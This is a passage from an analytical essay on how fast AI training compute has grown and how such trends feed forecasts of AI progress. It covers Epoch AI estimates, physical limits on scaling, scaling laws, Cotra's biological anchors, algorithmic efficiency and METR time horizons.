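| Start of the extrapolation | May 2020 (FLOP) | Error | March 2023 (FLOP) | Error |
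|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with games | 8 × 10²⁵ | 270× | 9 × 10²⁸ | 4,000× |
| Lohn and Musser's trend line | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6× | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 80× |
| AlphaGo Zero, updates only | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.2× | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 18× |

The last row matches GPT-3 almost exactly, but only by luck. Its starting point excludes the game-playing systems that OpenAI included when it measured the growth rate, so combining the two is inconsistent. No starting point would make the rate fit both GPT-3 and GPT-4, because every row's forecast grows about 1,000-fold between the two dates, while the actual increase was 68-fold, a doubling every 5.6 months.

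Sevilla and colleagues had published the same doubling time for milestone models in general a year before GPT-4. Their separate trend for very large models, with a doubling time of 9.9 months, would have predicted only an 11-fold increase. The long-run trend for milestone models in general gave a better forecast of the largest run than either trend fitted only to the largest runs.

### A slower trend that has held

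In 2024, Epoch AI checked whether growth of 4× to 5× a year from GPT-3 would have predicted the training compute of the largest later models. The table adds Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and the growth rates Epoch AI finds using only data from before GPT-3. Those rates are 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× a year for frontier models. Training compute is in FLOP.

| Model | Date | Epoch AI's estimate | At 4× | At 5× | At 3.2× | At 6.9× |
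|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁷ |

The first two rows are a weak test because Epoch AI had fitted the 4× to 5× range to data that included both models. A forecaster in 2020 could have justified any growth rate from 3× to 7× a year. That range also contains the right answers, but the estimates for 2025 at its two ends differ by a factor of about 50.

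Grok 4 is a fairer test, because it came out more than a year after Epoch AI recommended 4× to 5× a year as the baseline for future growth. It used 1,600 times as much training compute as GPT-3, or growth of 4.2× a year.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the training compute of frontier language models had grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. It notes that it has few figures for closed models after early 2025, so the most recent part of this trend is based on little data.

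### The largest known run

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5.8 million pfs-days. Its margin over its predecessor, Grok 3, is uncertain because Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in its cluster data but at 4.6 × 10²⁶ in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The same list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

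Newer estimates are informal. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum post, suggests that the largest models of late 2025, probably Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, used 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. That is 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no more than Grok 4 used.

If the largest run had kept growing at 4× to 5× a year after Grok 4, it would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the start of 2026 and reached 3 to 5 × 10²⁷ by December. Nobody has publicly identified such a run. The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) has an open question on whether anyone will train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, and notes that developers often keep these figures secret. The lack of a publicly known run may therefore be due to either slower growth or less disclosure.

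The hardware for a bigger run exists. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) describes a site that could have repeated Grok 4's training in about five weeks. Laboratories may have found better uses for their chips. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, they put a lot of compute into experiments to find out which training methods work before committing to a long run. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5.

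A company can now multiply its total compute every year while its largest training run grows more slowly. The compute of the largest run may therefore no longer be a good guide to a laboratory's ambitions, as it was before 2018.

### What drives the growth

Growth in training compute since 2018 has come from more chips, longer runs and faster chips, from largest contribution to smallest. In Epoch AI's breakdown, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale among the ten largest models at any time, and nearly half among the top five.

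Similarly, GPT-3 used 10,000 chips and Grok 4 used 200,000, 20 times as many. The remaining factor of 80 in training compute must come from faster chips, smaller number formats, longer training and any change in utilization.

Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5× a year. Chip performance per dollar has recently improved by 1.49× a year, and multiplying the two rates gives 5.2× a year, close to the measured growth in compute. Most of the growth therefore still depends on bigger budgets, as it did when Carey wrote.

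### Limits on longer runs and larger models

Epoch AI expects run length to stop contributing first. Training times have grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, but a run commits its developer to the chips and methods available at the start. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make compute about 3 times as effective each year and that better chips add a factor of 1.35, so starting a year later is worth a factor of 4.05. For a fixed finishing date, a run that lasts T years has to start T years earlier, and its value is proportional to

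T × 4.05⁻ᵀ

This is largest when T = 1/ln 4.05 ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. The formula gives a value 6% lower for a 12-month run and 30% lower for an 18-month run.

At current rates, the longest runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, compute growth would then fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or spreading a run over several sites.

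Using more chips makes communication a constraint again. Erdil (2024) calculated that moving data between and within chips will start to make training less efficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that delays will make runs beyond 2 × 10³¹ FLOP impossible with current methods. If training compute grows 4× to 5× a year from Grok 4, runs will reach the first threshold in late 2027 or early 2028. Larger batches, which eased communication limits before 2018, could raise that threshold if training still works with them.

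Data may run short as well. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that networks that use only a small part of their parameters for each token may need 240 training tokens per active parameter. Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter and token, so a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion unfiltered tokens before 2023. Repeating the data up to about five times seems to do little harm. Since the tokens needed grow only with the square root of compute, five passes over the archive would be enough for about 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The real limit is lower, because developers would filter out much of the text as not worth training on.

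### Limits on building and paying for more

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. The largest known data centre in November 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Lee expects the largest site at the end of 2027 to have enough capacity for 225 training runs of GPT-4's size per month, up from just over 20 two years earlier. That is growth of roughly 3.3× a year, so if a laboratory trains at one site and can't lengthen its runs, its training compute would grow by less than 5× a year.

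Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer to go from start to product release. With uncertain returns on hundreds of billions of dollars, investors will probably prefer to scale in smaller steps, checking what each model earns before they pay for the next.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest laboratories' use of them. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Laboratories can outgrow the market for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, a 20% share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

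According to late-2026 figures from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that 4× growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year. That spending is nearing 3% of US GDP. This is three times the share that Carey assumed a government could spend on a single training run, though it pays for all the industry's data centres. Carey concluded that only extraordinary economic growth could sustain the 2018 trend for more than about a decade, and Epoch AI now reaches a similar conclusion about a trend less than half as fast.

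## From a compute trend to a forecast of AI progress

Forecasting AI progress from training compute requires an assumption about how much progress more compute produces. If that assumption is wrong, even a perfect compute forecast gives the wrong date for an advance in AI.

### Matching the brain

The oldest such premise is that machines will match human ability once their hardware matches the brain. Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) estimates the brain's speed from the retina, which processes about ten images of a million points each second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes 10 × 1 million × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware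 match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s.

The hardware half of that forecast held up well. NVIDIA's V100 passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2017, if 16-bit additions and multiplications count as instructions. But Moravec's figure is the speed needed to run a trained mind, and it leaves out the computation needed to train it. A brain working at 10¹⁴ operations per second performs about 10²³ operations in 30 years. Training GPT-3 took about three times as many, and the model still did not match the abilities of a 30-year-old person.

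### Scaling laws

Scaling laws measure what compute buys directly, though in an odd currency. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with the best choice of model size,

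loss ∝ compute^(−0.050)

Loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) = 0.89, an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

A pure power law cannot continue forever, because it would eventually predict text perfectly, and nobody can know every next word. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. With N parameters and D training tokens, their formula is

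loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In the loss formula from "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", E is the loss due to the unpredictability of text itself, and the other two terms are the penalties for a finite network and finite data. From over 400 training runs, the paper concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. Kaplan and colleagues had put most of any increase into parameters.

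Their published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 experiments. The corrected constants give the following losses for Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their rule, and for a run with ten times its compute:

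| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for finite parameters | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 |

The total loss falls by less than 3%, even though the part above the floor falls by a third. The typical probability of the right token (e^(−loss)) rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and even a perfect model would reach only 16.2%. The difference between total loss and loss above the floor also explains most of the apparent conflict between the two laws. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) lists a compute exponent of 0.057 for the older fit and 0.155 to 0.178 for the newer one, but the newer exponent applies only to the loss above the floor.

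Either formula is safer for choosing a run's model size and amount of training data than for predicting the results of much larger runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the errors grew with the gap in compute.

### From loss to useful ability

Users care about what a model can do, and loss predicts that only loosely. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and much less training data. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only about 1% lower. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimizer, so the models differ in more than size and training data. Loss is an average over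 all tokens, most of which are ordinary words, so a large improvement on the few tokens that carry the answer to a hard question barely lowers it.

People who predicted the score directly did no better. Seventy-three competitive forecasters expected the best MMLU result to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 forecast in March 2022. A scaling law can therefore give good reason to expect the next model to be better without showing what it will be able to do.

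### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combined the brain comparison with scaling laws in a draft report of 2020. Cotra wanted the date of transformative AI, which she defined as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster, according to AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, as a probability distribution.
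2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms lower that requirement.
3. Estimate the largest run anyone could afford in each future year, from the price of computing and the growth of spending.
4. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that the affordable run would meet.

If 35% of the distribution lies below the compute affordable in some year, the chance of transformative AI by that year is 35%.

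The biological anchors supply the distribution in the first step. A low anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and a very high one is the computation all nervous systems performed during evolution. For the anchors in between, Cotra assumed a neural network that needs about as much computation to run as the brain, and used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples it needs. According to Epoch AI, Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

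The computation needed for each training example depends on the horizon, which is how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well. If feedback comes after an hour instead of a second, each example takes 3,600 times as much computation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, treats the choice of horizon as minor because the whole gap was about twelve orders of magnitude. But at the growth rate Cotra assumed, compute would take more than six years to grow by a factor of 3,600.

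The scaling law for the number of training examples also changed. In the discussion under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra explains that the report followed Kaplan and colleagues in assuming that data grows as N^0.8, where N is the size of the network, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should grow as N. A tenfold larger network then needs 100 times the compute instead of 63 times. The discovery made training more efficient, but it pushes this forecast later because the anchor fixes the size of the network. A forecaster who fixed a target loss instead would have moved the date earlier.

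### How growth in spending moves the date

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected total growth of 3.6× a year, including a factor of 1.3 from algorithms. If chip performance per dollar grows 1.33× a year, spending on the largest run must grow about 2.1× a year to make up the rest. The table replaces Cotra's distribution with a single requirement, 10¹² times the largest run of 2020, and varies how fast spending grows.

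| Growth in spending per year | Gain from algorithms per year | Total growth per year | Year the lines cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2070 |
| 1.5× | 1.3× | 2.6× | 2049 |
| 2.1× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 2041 |
| 2.1× until 2030, then none | 1.3× | 3.6×, then 1.7× | 2057 |
| 3.5× | 1.3× | 6.1× | 2035 |
| 2.1× | 3.0× | 8.4× | 2033 |

Spending alone can move the forecast date by 35 years. If the spending boom ends in 2030, the date comes 16 years later than if it continues. Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs became very expensive, which helps explain why the original median was later than 2041.

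The forecast later changed in roughly the way the last row of the table shows. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which let AI speed up AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox compared the forecast's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Spending and chip prices had followed the forecast fairly well, but algorithms had improved about 3× a year instead of 1.3×, and total growth was 10.7× a year. With these inputs, Davidson's model gives 2030.

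Astral Codex Ten concludes that one badly estimated parameter spoiled an otherwise excellent model. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the corrected model matches what many forecasters now believe rather than an observed date or compute requirement.

### Revisions and critics

Long before that comparison, Cotra had moved the median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 over two years (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The main reason for the change was that Cotra had earlier pictured a system that could do nearly all remote work, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, and that training with short feedback loops might suffice for it. *I underestimated AI capabilities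 again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that Cotra's January 2026 predictions about software engineering soon looked much too conservative.

Critics disagreed about which part of the forecast was weakest. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a change of method that no smooth efficiency term could represent. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. No such replacement has appeared, though his argument did imply earlier dates. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the result depended almost entirely on Moore's law continuing, and added that the algorithmic estimate came from one paper on image classifiers. The second point turned out to matter more. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that using single values for such uncertain trends made the forecast overconfident. Cotra's range gave less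 than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast, which supports his objection.

Holden Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary of the method on Cold Takes, he concedes that it is complex and has little history behind it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends a weaker use of it. If affordable compute will pass even some of the extreme anchors this century, it is hard to argue that hardware rules out transformative AI in that time. This argument holds despite most errors in the inputs, but it gives little help in choosing between forecasts of 2030 and 2050.

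### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) was Cotra's main source on algorithms. Hernandez and Brown counted how many operations later networks needed to match AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. GoogLeNet (2014) needed 11 times fewer passes through the images but 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass, for an efficiency gain of 4.3×. EfficientNet (2019) needed 22 times fewer passes and half the arithmetic per pass, for a gain of 44×, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months.

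The measured efficiency gain depends on how long the baseline, AlexNet, is trained. AlexNet was within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have cut the gain to 30×. Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. In translation, the first Transformer matched the sequence-to-sequence network with 61 times less compute after three years. Cotra nevertheless assumed that efficiency would double only every 2.5 years, because researchers can tune their methods to a fixed benchmark but cannot yet do so for transformative AI.

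Efficiency and physical compute combine into effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of some reference year:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency relative to the reference year

For 2012 to 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied OpenAI's estimate of 300,000-fold growth in training compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase. The growth estimate includes the compute used for AlphaGo Zero's games. Hernandez and Brown thought the efficiency figure was too low because it measures only reductions in the compute needed to reach an old result. Scaling up DQN, the early Atari program, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo might have taken more than 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute, but a benchmark that starts with AlphaGo would not count that reduction.

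### Gains that depend on scale

Multiplying growth in compute by gains in algorithmic efficiency assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption for language models, where an earlier estimate had put the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000×. They removed modern improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and found that most gave less than a 2× gain. Together with the change from older networks, the improvements gave a 7.9× gain, well below the 21.7× expected from multiplying the separate gains.

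The picture changed when they varied the size of the run. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language work before 2017 and that read text one token at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. This happens whenever the two loss curves have different slopes. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) for the old method and as C^(−b) for the new one, with b larger than a, then the saving grows as

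C^(1 − a/b)

and has no single value. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the total gain is about 3,360×, compared with perhaps 20× for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Two changes account for 88% of the larger gain on a logarithmic scale. One is the switch to Transformers, and the other is the better balance of parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant at 2× relative to ordinary Transformers.

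The extrapolation is long, starting from networks with at most 29 million parameters, so a modest error in the LSTM's slope would change the total a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading of the result, that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they were working on large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for improvements that help at a fixed size.

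Whether efficiency gains depend on scale matters a great deal for forecasts of a slowdown. If they don't, a laboratory whose compute stops growing still gains about 3× a year from efficiency, but if they do, slower compute growth also slows the efficiency gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight line against the logarithm of compute. It assumes that better algorithms raise the line without changing its slope, and leaves testing that assumption to later work. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also keeps effective compute despite the objection that efficiency may depend on scale, partly because large AI laboratories use that measure in their own planning.

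### Forecasting a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a forecast in which slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. The forecast uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

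Their model first makes the horizon a function of effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. It then makes efficiency depend on the compute E that researchers use for experiments:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Here λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If C and E both grow at the same rate as a laboratory's total research compute, and the horizon is a power of effective compute, then the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 14.

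Whitfill and colleagues then use OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI will be able to do one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the progress needed falls in the slower period.

The model leaves out research labour, including labour by AI, so it excludes by assumption the case where AI systems improve algorithms quickly without more hardware. If that happens, the delays will probably be shorter than the model's estimates.

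A forecast based on total research compute avoids the common error of tracking only the largest training run, which can leave out most of a company's research compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The shares for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%.

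Cotra used the brain to estimate how much compute would be required, but other forecasters use time horizons. The AI Futures Project predicts when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's original model used time horizons to set the effective compute required. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 within three months. Measured tasks are a better guide than brain size, but a shift of more than a year in that time shows that the forecast date is still very uncertain.

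### Compute as an effect of success

All these forecasts treat compute as the cause of AI progress, although success also attracts the money that buys compute. Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012, the year of AlexNet, to $40 billion in 2018, according to figures that Hernandez and Brown cite. When compute, staff and capability all rise together, a chart of capability against compute overstates the effect of compute because it includes some of what the staff achieved.

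The best evidence that compute itself improves models comes from experiments that vary compute and hold the methods fixed. Kaplan and colleagues did this for loss. Whitfill and colleagues looked for the same effect on time horizons in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in compute but hardly in algorithms. A single slope on logarithmic scales explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, or 95% after a correction for unbalanced training data. Investors' enthusiasm cannot explain why larger models within a family did better. However, the relation flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive.

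These experiments show that more compute helps, but not how much of past progress came from it. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale. That estimate requires separating the effect of scale from that of algorithms, which is hard if the best algorithms help only in large training runs. A model's performance also affects a forecast's input, because a disappointing model would lower future compute and an unexpectedly good one would raise it.

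### What reasoning training changed

Since September 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI reports that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without such training. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts growth in METR's measure at about 10× a year, up from 3× before 2024. On a logarithmic scale, both rates slightly more than doubled, while the compute of the largest training runs grew no faster than before.

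This is a serious problem for any fixed conversion from compute to ability. A forecaster who assumed 6 points a year would have expected the index to rise 13 points in the 26 months to November 2026. It rose about 30, or 14 points a year. The faster rise also weakens the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, who fitted it to a period they treat as having one constant rate.

One reply is that reasoning training was a one-time gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was equivalent to using ten times as much compute in the main training run, though it requires more computation for every answer. In Cotra's framework, that is one order of magnitude out of twelve, or about a year of progress at the recent growth rate of effective compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly argues that reinforcement learning was catching up with the scale of the earlier training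 on text, and that this catch-up would move the long-run trend forward by less than a year. "METR Time Horizons" predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute.

Forecasters have found it hard to predict when that slowdown will come. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggested that OpenAI saw weaker returns from more training on text than from reinforcement learning, and expected compute growth to start slowing in about four years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) expected progress to be decidedly faster in 2026 than in 2025, reversing its author's earlier prediction that it would be slightly slower.

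The index does not yet support the idea of a small, one-time gain. It rose 17 points more than it would have at the older rate of 6 points a year, which is nearly three years of growth at that rate, and Epoch AI still described the rise as linear in November 2026. If reinforcement learning is only catching up, the frontier should eventually slow towards the older rate even while compute keeps growing.
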